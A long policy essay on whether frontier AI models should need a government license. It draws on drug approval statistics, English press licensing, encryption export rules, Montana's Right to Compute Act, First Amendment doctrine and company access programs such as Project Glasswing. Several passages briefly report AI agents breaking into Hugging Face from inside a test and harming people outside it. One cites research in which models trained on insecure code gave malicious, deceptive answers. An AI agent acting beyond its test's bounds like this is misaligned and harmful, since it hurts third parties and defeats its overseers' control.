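David Seidman, a political scientist, wrote that attempts to weigh the risks and benefits of drug regulation met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from the policy community. Peltzman's estimate is open to doubt because his model relied on only 15 years of data, and because thalidomide may have frightened companies and doctors as well as legislators, in which case some of the decline would have happened anyway. Peltzman's partial answer was that America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961 but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. British doctors had actually prescribed thalidomide, so fear alone probably doesn't explain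 the difference.

The market-share test is less convincing because it assumes that four years of experience will reveal whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, and they and their doctors may credit the pill. Clinical trials exist because ordinary experience is often wrong about this. Peltzman also reported that the judgments of hospitals and expert panels did not change his conclusion, but experts who relied on the same experience could have made the same mistake.

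The paper also left out drug safety, so it doesn't show whether the approval system as a whole was worth having. It estimates the cost of adding proof of effectiveness to an existing safety requirement. Nobody proposes licensing frontier models to keep customers from wasting money on bad ones, but the paper is still relevant to AI because it shows that demanding more evidence can more than halve the number of new products, and that the products lost may have been as good as the rest.

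*Peltzman Revisited*, a later working paper, examines two recent occasions when regulators relaxed or sped up approval. After a 2017 law eased the entry of generic drugs, more companies sold them and prices fell, and these gains outweighed the harm from weaker incentives to invent new drugs. The paper also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Both cases favor faster approval more than a typical new drug would, because a generic copies a medicine that regulators already understand and delay is unusually harmful during a pandemic.

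### How often should a useless drug pass?

A drug regulator can make a Type I error (a false positive) by approving a drug that doesn't work, or a Type II error (a false negative) by rejecting one that does. For a trial of a given size, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. For example, an agency that rejected every drug would make no Type I errors, but it would keep every effective drug off the market.

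By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a useless drug. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) note that this limit came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less harm than denying a dying patient a treatment. They calculated what the limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

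Their method measures each error by its harm to patients' health. For rejecting a drug that worked, the harm per patient was the severity of the disease, which they rated from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death) using data on how many patients it killed and how badly it disabled the rest. For approving a drug that didn't work, they assumed it would have side effects and used the average harm from medical treatment, 0.07 on the same scale. They also counted harm during the trial, when some volunteers take a useless drug and everyone else waits for a good one. Assuming that half of all drugs tested would work, they found the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

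| Disease | Cost of rejecting a good drug (per patient) | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.56% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one, so the regulator should tolerate many more false positives. For prostate cancer, it is less harmful, and the usual 2.5 percent limit on false positives is too lenient. That limit is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lenient for the other five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal limits of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

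These rates depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs tested would work. If only one in ten did, and 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer went through the trial that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, about 99 good drugs and 251 useless ones would pass. Their method would then set a stricter pass mark. A lenient regulator might itself lower the share of tested drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to test weak candidates. The calculation is stronger evidence against using one standard for every disease than for setting it at 27.86 percent for any of them.

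The FDA has moved some way toward more flexible statistics. Bayesian analysis combines a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. The agency published guidance on it for medical devices in 2010 but held back on drugs until recently, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The FDA now has draft guidance for drugs too, but the draft's first approach to designing a trial is to calibrate it to the Type I error rate, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes. Using earlier evidence is also different from letting sicker patients accept more risk, which is what Montazerhodjat and Lo wanted.

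### The victims nobody can name

Doctors could identify the people Massengill's medicine had killed. But a patient who dies while a good drug is under review seems to have died of the disease. Nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved, and their families have no reason to blame the regulator.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes two habits of mind that make this worse. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so harm from a new drug feels worse than going without a cure they never had. They also judge how serious a risk is by how easily they can think of examples, and examples of people harmed by delay are hard to think of.

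Officials have their own reasons to be cautious. President Kennedy rightly gave Kelsey an award for keeping thalidomide off the U.S. market. Reviewers can expect a congressional hearing if they approve a drug as harmful as thalidomide, but they probably won't get an award for approving a good drug a year early, because nobody can identify the people who were saved by the earlier approval.

One way to find the missing benefits is to look abroad, as Peltzman did with Britain, but that works only if another country has different rules. Another is to ask patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that patients at FDA meetings viewed risks and benefits differently from the agency. People with a fatal disease at least know who they are, but people who would have benefited from a discovery by an unreleased AI model don't.

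An AI regulator wouldn't necessarily be too cautious. AI companies have the money to advertise what the public is missing, and some of the harm from AI is also hard to trace. The victim of an automated fraud may never find out which model wrote the messages.

### Adding the power to refuse

The same reasoning can be applied to releasing an AI system. Let p be the chance that the system is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous system, and B the benefit people lose if the government withholds a safe one. The expected cost of release is p times L. The expected cost of withholding is (1 − p) times B, because people lose the benefit only if the system was safe. Release is therefore better when

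pL < (1 − p)B

or, rearranged, when p is less than B/(B + L). That fraction is the standard of proof, and under affirmative safety it could serve as the regulator's maximum acceptable risk.

Suppose B is 1 and L is 99, so a dangerous release does 99 times as much harm as withholding a safe system. The government should then release a system only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1 percent. At 2 percent, the expected harm is 1.98 from releasing it and 0.98 from withholding it, so the government should withhold it.

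This leaves out what might happen to the power to withhold. Officials could use it to favor a friendly company, punish a critical one or keep the best systems for themselves. Let q be the chance of serious abuse and C the loss it would cause. Release is now better when

pL < (1 − p)B + qC

If q is 1 percent and C is 150, the possibility of abuse adds 1.5 to the expected loss from withholding, which rises to 2.48. The expected loss from release is still 1.98, so release is now the better choice. The highest acceptable chance of danger rises from 1 percent to 2.5 percent.

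It is a mistake to treat either licensing or its absence as neutral, because the first in effect sets qC at zero and the second sets pL at zero.

The result reverses only because C is so large. At 150, an abuse of power is 1.5 times as bad as releasing a dangerous system. If C were 50, the expected harm from withholding would be 1.48, and withholding would still be better. Critics of licensing therefore have to argue explicitly either that abuse would be about as bad as the disaster the license is meant to prevent, or that it is much more likely than 1 percent. Some of them believe one or both of these claims.

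The model also assumes that withholding a system removes the danger. But someone might steal the system, the developer might use it internally, or a foreign company might build something similar. If withholding removed only half the danger and nobody abused the power, the loss would be 1.97 from withholding and 1.98 from release, practically a tie.

Another assumption is that release carries no risk of concentrating power, but a company free to release the most capable system in the world might also become powerful enough to abuse its position. If that risk also came to 1.5, it would cancel out the risk of official abuse, and withholding would again be better.

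The example also counts the whole risk of abuse against one decision, although a licensing agency has its power whether or not it approves a particular system. If the agency made ten such decisions and the total risk stayed the same, each decision's share would be only 0.15, and withholding would be better, at 1.13 against 1.98. This suggests that qC matters more in deciding whether to create an agency than in deciding what an existing agency should do about a particular model.

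Finally, the model assumes that the choice is permanent, that every system is either safe or dangerous, and that the benefits of a withheld system are lost forever. If the government instead delays release for a few months, people lose only part of B, and the government may learn something about p in the meantime.

### Weak and strong precaution

The formula needs an estimate of p, and for a new technology there may not be a good one. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases, but some versions of it are much stronger than others.

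The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to this. The weak version would allow a government to regulate frontier models before anyone had proved them dangerous, but it doesn't favor a license over an audit law.

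The strong version, as Sunstein defines it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Approving a new drug might harm patients, and so might keeping it from them. Banning nuclear power avoids one danger but may increase the use of coal. He argues that people find the principle clear because they are looking at only one of the risks.

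The legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a way to shift the burden of proving safety to companies, which must then research the risks. Drug law supports him on this point. Massengill had no legal reason to test its medicine for toxicity in 1937, but would have had one a year later. If the standard of proof is complete safety, however, Sunstein's objection applies again.

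The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more complete reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He agrees that ignoring very unlikely harms isn't enough, because a precaution may have harmful effects that are just as likely as the ones it prevents. He proposes two tests. The first, consistency, is that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that it would also forbid. The second, efficiency, is that a government should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

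A rule that restricts anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe would favor a carbon tax, for example, because climate change could severely harm many millions of people. The rule would also forbid the tax if the tax could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but Steel argues that it would not, since it would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050.

An AI license would pass the consistency test if its worst plausible effects were higher prices and some ruined startups. It would fail if a government could plausibly use it to make itself impossible to remove, since that would be a catastrophe too. The same standard of evidence has to apply to both dangers, so defenders of licensing can't demand proof of this one while accepting speculation about dangerous models. Even a license that passed would have to be less burdensome than any other consistent precaution, which might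 include inspections without a license.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* objects that his approach can count the same harm two or three times, because he applies precaution to the science, to the choice of rule and to the final decision. This could easily happen with AI. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous might report 4 percent to be safe. The agency might then halve the acceptable risk to allow for error, and the law might require it to refuse when in doubt. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they set a stricter standard than anyone would have chosen.

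The review also criticizes Steel for leaving "catastrophe" vague. It is hard to see how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one, and harder still with a political one. His tests show what the two sides have to compare, but they don't provide the figures for the comparison.

### What drug trials have that AI tests lack

A drug trial exposes a limited number of people to a drug before everyone else can take it. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each patient's response is independent of the others', so 1,000 patients provide 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. A thousand copies of an AI model don't provide independent evidence, because they share the same flaws and may work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. That attack started inside a test but affected people who had not volunteered for it.

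A developer could first offer a model to a few thousand users. This would probably reveal common problems such as bad medical advice, but testing with honest users could not show what a terrorist would do with the model.

A trial also has an agreed endpoint, the result it measures, such as the level of a chemical in the blood. Without one, the regulator can't define a false positive. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of an agreed endpoint among the main obstacles to approving frontier models. Somebody would have to write a specific and complete list of requirements for a safe model and design a reliable test for each.

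*Certified Safe* bases its own proposal mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission to begin training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would set the requirements and the developer would plan a test for each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would state the conditions under which the developer could deploy it. The advantage over a single test at the end is that the regulator could also check the developer's security while the model was still in training. But regulators who write requirements for a new airplane have a good idea of what makes airplanes crash. Nobody understands frontier models that well, and writing the requirements during training doesn't change that.

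The biggest difference is who takes the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer who tries an unproven drug bears most of the danger and gets most of the benefit, so it makes sense for the standard to depend on the severity of the disease. An AI model may endanger people who have never used it, so the standard can't depend in the same way on its users' willingness to accept risk.

This difference isn't absolute, since the babies harmed by thalidomide hadn't agreed to anything either. Drug regulators are stricter when they have to protect people other than the patient. An AI regulator would have to protect other people in almost every serious case, so there is a stronger argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer than there is with most drugs. But there is also more reason to fear an AI regulator, because it could have more influence over what people read or say than an official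 who blocks a sleeping pill.

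## Press licensing and right-to-compute laws: putting the burden on the restrictor

For much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, nobody in England could lawfully print a book without official approval. The reaction against that system helped produce a rule opposite to the one for drugs. The government has to justify stopping a publication, rather than the author having to justify releasing it. Some American legislators now want a similar rule for computers.

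The crown chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, in 1557 to prevent the publication of seditious and heretical books. According to Dobranski's *Principle and Politics*, before 1640 an author needed approval from a government censor, often a clergyman, and then from the Company. The Company charged a fee to enter the book and its owner in a register. In 1641 Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that had upheld this system. Journeymen then opened their own shops and pirated the established firms' books.

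The Stationers' Company asked Parliament in April 1643 to restore order, as Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008) recounts. It argued that "severe Examiners" would suppress harmful books, and that its members needed exclusive rights to the titles they owned, partly because widows and orphans lived on the income. Parliament, which had failed to control the press by itself, ordered two months later that nobody could print a book or pamphlet until a licenser approved it and the Company registered it.

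The House of Commons appointed 12 licensers for divinity alone, listed in British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* (1911). Others handled law, medicine, mathematics and almanacs, according to the Folger Shakespeare Library. The Stationers' Company's officers could search for unlicensed presses, break down doors and arrest authors. Mendle's *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (2009) describes the order as the joint work of Parliament and the Stationers. This is a clear case of regulatory capture, since the leading firms asked for licensing, helped to enforce it and used it against their competitors.

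### Milton's case against the licensers

The poet John Milton had a personal reason to object, since the Company had tried to suppress his pamphlets on divorce, according to *Exhibition item no 38* from Christ's College, Cambridge. He addressed Parliament directly in *Areopagitica* (1644).

Milton doubted that licensing books would attract capable people. He argued that anyone learned enough to judge every new book would find it unbearable to read them all, so the work would fall to people who were "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". An AI licensing agency could have a similar problem, because the people best able to judge a frontier model can often earn more by building one. Milton also thought even a wise licenser would approve only what most people already believed, because his commission required it.

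Milton also argued that licensing treated innocent people as suspects. If a court ordered a convicted libeler to get an examiner's signature on everything he wrote, people would regard that as a disgraceful punishment, yet Parliament had imposed it on the whole nation. He thought licensing would fail anyway because corrupting ideas would spread by other routes, and he trusted that truth would prevail over falsehood in open debate.

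Milton opposed licensing books before publication, but he did not defend a free press in the modern sense. He would not tolerate Catholicism, and he wanted the state to punish harmful books severely after publication. He also praised an earlier order of Parliament that had required printers only to register their names. He suspected that "old patentees and monopolizers" in the book trade had persuaded Parliament to go further and require licenses.

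### How the license lapsed

Parliament did not take his advice. It passed a new Licensing Act in 1662, which was in force until 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. The act still combined censorship with protection for the Stationers.

When renewal came up, the philosopher John Locke wrote a memorandum against it. He mentioned the "liberty to print" but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", according to Deazley's *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008). The Company had a monopoly on the classical authors and sold badly printed editions at high prices. Locke thought it absurd for any living person to claim ownership of books written before printing existed. He proposed that every book carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would be responsible for anything illegal in it unless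 he could produce the person he got it from.

Locke's friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, presented similar objections to the House of Commons. The Commons told the House of Lords that the act had failed in its purpose, that courts could already punish seditious books, and that the Company had abused its monopoly. The Lords gave way in April 1695, and the act expired in May.

Few of these reasons had to do with free speech, and Parliament had not decided to stop regulating the press. Clarke's own committee drafted a bill that would have kept licensing for books on religion, law and affairs of state. Deazley thinks the bill failed mainly because it did not protect the booksellers' property. It was the first of twelve attempts in ten years to regulate the press again. Only one succeeded, a law against blasphemy. The government could still prosecute authors for seditious libel, and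 said so within a month of the act's expiry.

Because the act was temporary, it would lapse unless its supporters won a vote to renew it. Its opponents could block renewal without persuading anyone that censorship was wrong, since the monopoly alone had turned enough people against the act. An AI licensing law with an expiry date would give its critics the same advantage, and the agency would have to justify its power again every few years.

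### Why stopping a book is worse than punishing its author

A prior restraint is a government measure that prevents people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterward. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone defined freedom of the press as freedom from prior restraints, and he thought it was compatible with punishing authors after publication. Allowing punishment but not prior restraint may seem backwards, because most authors would rather have a book blocked than go to prison.

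Licensing can block more lawful books than punishment does, partly because it requires authors to get permission before prosecutors have to prove anything. Suppose 100 authors each write a book, and one book is a criminal libel. Under a system of punishment, prosecutors must find that book and prove their case in court, while the other 99 appear without anyone's permission. Under licensing, all 100 authors have to wait. An examiner might refuse ten books to be sure of stopping the one, without proving anything to a jury. The public could not tell that he was wrong about nine of them because it would never read them. The American legal scholar Thomas Emerson added in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) that a censor's job is to find things to censor, so he is likely to find too many.

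Punishment afterward is not much use if publication itself does irreversible damage. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A federal judge forbade it, reasoning that free speech could not extend to information capable of ending all speech (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. The case helps both sides, because it shows that a court may accept prior restraint when the danger is great enough, but also that the restraint is futile if other people can publish the same thing.

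### The presumption of liberty

Philosophers have defended a broader version of this rule, called the presumption of liberty, which covers conduct as well as publication. It requires anyone who interferes with other people to justify doing so, rather than requiring those people to justify being left alone.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to coerce an adult, and he later wrote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), advised legislators to leave people free when the reasons for and against a prohibition are equally strong. Gerald Gaus made this burden of proof a principle of justice, arguing that people do not owe others a general account of what they do and that interfering with them without justification is wrong in itself.

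Under a presumption of freedom, a government that wants to forbid something has to name the harm it hopes to prevent. That is much less onerous than making people justify their freedom. They would need an acceptable reason to take a walk, write a letter or run a program, and whoever judged the reasons would control their lives.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that one will cause serious harm. He argued that society can deal with most problems as they appear.

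Imposing a risk on other people is arguably a way of interfering with them. Mill accepted this, writing that conduct that creates a definite risk of damage to others falls outside the province of liberty. Suppose a company runs a model with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The people who might die can appeal to the presumption against interference just as the company can, because they too want to be left alone.

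The company can't reply that only actual harm counts, since that would excuse someone who fires into a crowd and misses. But if every risk counted, nobody could drive to work without permission. Feinberg proposed a sliding scale: the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to justify a prohibition, and the more useful the activity, the more risk people should accept. If a drive to work has one chance in ten million of killing somebody, its expected toll is a ten-millionth of a death, compared with 100 deaths for the model, so the model is a much better candidate for restriction.

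That works only if someone knows how likely the harm is. If nobody does, the company will say its critics must show that the risk is large, and the critics will say the company must show that it is small. The presumption of liberty can't settle the dispute, because each side has a liberty to protect.

The presumption also doesn't specify how much proof is enough. Feinberg's version only breaks ties, so a slightly stronger case for prohibition would defeat it, whereas Thierer asks for a compelling case. A legislator who accepts the presumption could therefore license every frontier model on modest evidence, or never find the evidence sufficient. By contrast, the formula for weighing errors in drug approval yields a standard of proof but doesn't settle who must meet it.

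Mill's example of a dangerous product was poison. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for honest purposes. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that the police could trace a murderer. His argument is weaker as a case for registering AI models instead of licensing them. A register works for poison because a poisoner expects to be alive and within reach of the police afterward, and will probably kill only a few people before they catch him. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the person responsible might not expect to survive or be caught, and many people could die before the police could act.

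### When encryption code needed a license

American officials have required licenses to publish software before. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a weapon. Exporting it required a State Department license, and posting the code online could count as exporting it because foreigners could download it. In 1994 the department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could freely export a book with encryption code printed in it but needed a license for a disk containing the same code.

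Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He sued the government, arguing that its license requirement stopped him from teaching his method, presenting it at conferences or publishing it. A federal court ruled in 1996 that the requirement was a prior restraint. In 1999 an appeals panel reached the same conclusion, by two votes to one, about source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge their decisions.

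The victory did not last as a precedent, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government changed the rules before they did. From January 2000, people could post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they notified the government, which replaced licensing with something close to registration.

Critics of AI licensing can fairly cite this history. Online shopping and banking depend on strong encryption, and the license did little to stop foreigners from writing their own. However, the officials who feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police were also right. The country accepted that harm because it was tolerable and the benefits were larger, but people dispute whether the same is true of frontier models. The government also had commercial reasons to relax the rules, since American companies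 were losing sales abroad. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of what the courts would have decided or whether a government would give way over AI, especially since the US government used export restrictions against two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Advocates of a right to compute want legislatures to put the burden on the government before any restriction exists, rather than depend on a case like Bernstein's. The Montana Legislature imposed that burden with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

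The preamble to Montana's act says that governments increasingly propose far-reaching limits on owning and using computers, but it also mentions technology leaders who fear that some uses threaten public safety. Section 2 finds that the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools.

Under section 3, if the government infringes those rights by restricting people's ability to own or use computational resources privately for lawful purposes, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Section 7 defines computational resources broadly, including hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning. Its definition of government actions covers permits, tests and conditions as well as outright bans, so a state license for AI developers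 would clearly count. It also requires a compelling interest to be "of the highest order" and the government to have no less restrictive way to achieve it.

If Montana required a license to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest. The state would also have to show that registration or regular audits would not prevent those deaths, and that the threshold did not cover many harmless models. If experts disagreed about how dangerous such models were, the state would probably lose, whereas under affirmative safety the same disagreement would count against the developer.

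Section 7 lists four interests that automatically count as compelling. The government may require a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure, act against fraud, protect people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and deal with nuisances such as noise from data centers. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Section 4 imposes the act's only safety duty. Anyone who uses a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan that already meets federal requirements is enough. The operator has to write the policy only after deploying the system and does not have to submit it to anyone. A system is "critical" if it makes, or is a substantial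 factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The act also exempts software that answers questions in ordinary language under a policy against unlawful content. A chatbot that a dam's engineers relied on to decide when to open the gates might therefore fall outside the rule.

An earlier version, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, would have required operators of such systems to be able to shut them down, and would have allowed restrictions on computing only for public health or safety. Legislators dropped both provisions, which gave the state more reasons to restrict computing and infrastructure operators fewer obligations.

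The remaining sections leave intellectual property and federal law unaffected, keep the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it, and specify where the act goes in the state code and when it takes effect. The act appears in the Montana Code Annotated as *Right to compute* (2025), in a chapter on state actions that affect private property.

The act is weaker than its name suggests. It binds only the state and local governments, so it could not block a federal licensing law. It protects only "lawful purposes", and the state could argue that training a dangerous model is no longer lawful once a statute forbids it. It creates no penalty or new right to sue. Because the act is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal it or override it with a licensing law, unless a court decided that the state constitution itself contains a right to compute.

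Because of that last weakness, supporters in New Hampshire have proposed a constitutional amendment. Ohio legislators introduced a right-to-compute bill in 2025. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted one based on the same idea.

### What a federal licensing law could survive

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous models and looked for grounds on which a court might strike down such a law. They conclude that a law requiring a license to release models could survive if Congress drafted it carefully, but that secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend.

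Congress would have to pass a new statute, because the Supreme Court does not let agencies claim powers of great economic and political importance without clear authority. A court would then have to decide what part of AI, if any, is speech. Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train a model probably are, since engineers write, read and discuss them. They think the finished weights probably aren't, because weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody can read. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which they say the appeals court refused to protect in Bernstein's case. That precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the judges limited their ruling to source code and the court later withdrew it.

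They also expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court recognizes a right to receive speech as well, and has applied it even to foreign propaganda. So even if a model's weights had no protection, its developer might still argue that blocking the model would stop millions of people from speaking and reading.

If a court accepted some version of that argument, the government's burden would depend on how the court classified the restriction.

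| How the court sees the rule | What the government must show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates speech without regard to its content | It is substantially related to an important interest | A test of whether a model can break into computers on its own |
| It targets particular content | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | A requirement that models refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon |
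| It forbids publication in advance | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | An order that bans a paper on training methods |

The wording in the last row comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused destruction on the scale needed to meet that standard. The attack on Hugging Face gives the government a better example than it had then, but a break-in that the victim discovered and disclosed falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

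A general licensing system would face a different test. Courts allow officials to license speech if the law has clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher think an AI license could meet these conditions. But they also want developers to make a safety case before release, which is difficult to combine with the government's burden. When the evidence is inconclusive, a developer who must prove safety would fail to do so, but a government that must justify a refusal would fail too. Requiring developers to prove safety might therefore be unconstitutional for any model whose release a court treated as speech.

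Among the pending bills, the draft that Anthropic has promoted fits the conditions well because it would require the Commerce Department to prove its case to a judge. The FRONTIER Act fits them less well because a developer could spend weeks under a provisional order before a court reviewed it.

A licensing law could avoid most of these conditions if it had nothing to do with content. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago rule requiring permits for large events in parks, because it applied to every group whatever its message. Mark and Scher hope courts will treat tests for power-seeking or deception the same way. They admit that the line is hard to draw, since language models mostly produce text, and testing a model's behavior usually means testing what it writes. They also cite research in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes gave malicious and deceptive answers on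 unrelated subjects. Changing a model to pass a weapons test might similarly change what it writes about politics.

The precedents still favor the government where the danger is concrete. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Lower courts have let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, and restrict code that helps people make untraceable guns. Mark and Scher think a court would find biological weapons a more persuasive reason for a license than loss of control, which may seem too abstract. Courts might therefore approve a license meant to prevent biological weapons but reject one meant to prevent loss of control, even though some people support licensing mainly for the second reason.

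### A model acts as well as speaks

Milton wrote that books were as lively as the dragon's teeth of Greek myth, which grew into armed men when sown. He meant that readers might act on what they read. An AI agent can act without a reader, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

AI differs from the press in two ways that weaken the comparison. Milton expected truth to beat falsehood if both could appear in print, but an argument can't stop a cyberattack. He also expected the state to burn a harmful book and punish whoever was responsible. A government can shut down a model that runs on one company's computers, but it can't recover every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

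The analogy to press licensing remains strong for much of what people do with AI. Someone who asks a model to explain a tax bill or help write a speech against the government is reading and writing, and refusing a license would interfere with both. How well the analogy holds therefore depends on what a license restricts. Milton's argument against press licensing applies strongly to a rule that nobody may offer a chatbot without approval, but it has little bearing on a rule against giving an untested agent control of a power station.

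Even a license that covered only dangerous actions could affect speech, because most frontier models are used for both speech and actions, and one official would decide whether the whole model could stay on the market. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, written in the week of Altman's 2023 hearing, calls licensing "a backhanded attempt to license speech". The group, which campaigns for less regulation, asks whether officials would have approved GIPPR, a conservative alternative to ChatGPT. The article offers no evidence that they would have refused. But a developer awaiting a decision on cybersecurity would know that the same officials could read the model's answers about the president, and the developer might tone those answers down without being asked.

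## Access decided by the companies themselves

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost everyone who wanted to use the model needed the company's permission, although no law required Anthropic to get permission for the release. This differed from licensing because the company was refusing access to its own product and no official made the decision, but the immediate result was the same for a security researcher who needed the model.

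### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

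The skills that let Mythos Preview repair software can also be used to break into it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start. It chose 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, could apply through a separate program. Anthropic's announcement included no way for anyone else to apply or appeal.

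In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Organizations had spent two months lobbying to be let in, according to Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic chose organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to decide who goes first, but a regional hospital would rarely qualify, however badly it needed protection.

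A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version that diverts risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. The company still sells the two versions separately. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, for vetted organizations, and Fable 5.2, for the public, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, so the public loses little outside the restricted subjects. Anthropic decides what each customer may do within those subjects.

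Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists detailed requirements and sets a two-day target for answering applications for the lowest level. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application. It may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. In April, the company had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work.

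### OpenAI's tiers

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI objected to this way of choosing defenders. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals through identity checks and objective criteria, which it would automate over time. But it reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on hacking, for a limited group it had vetted.

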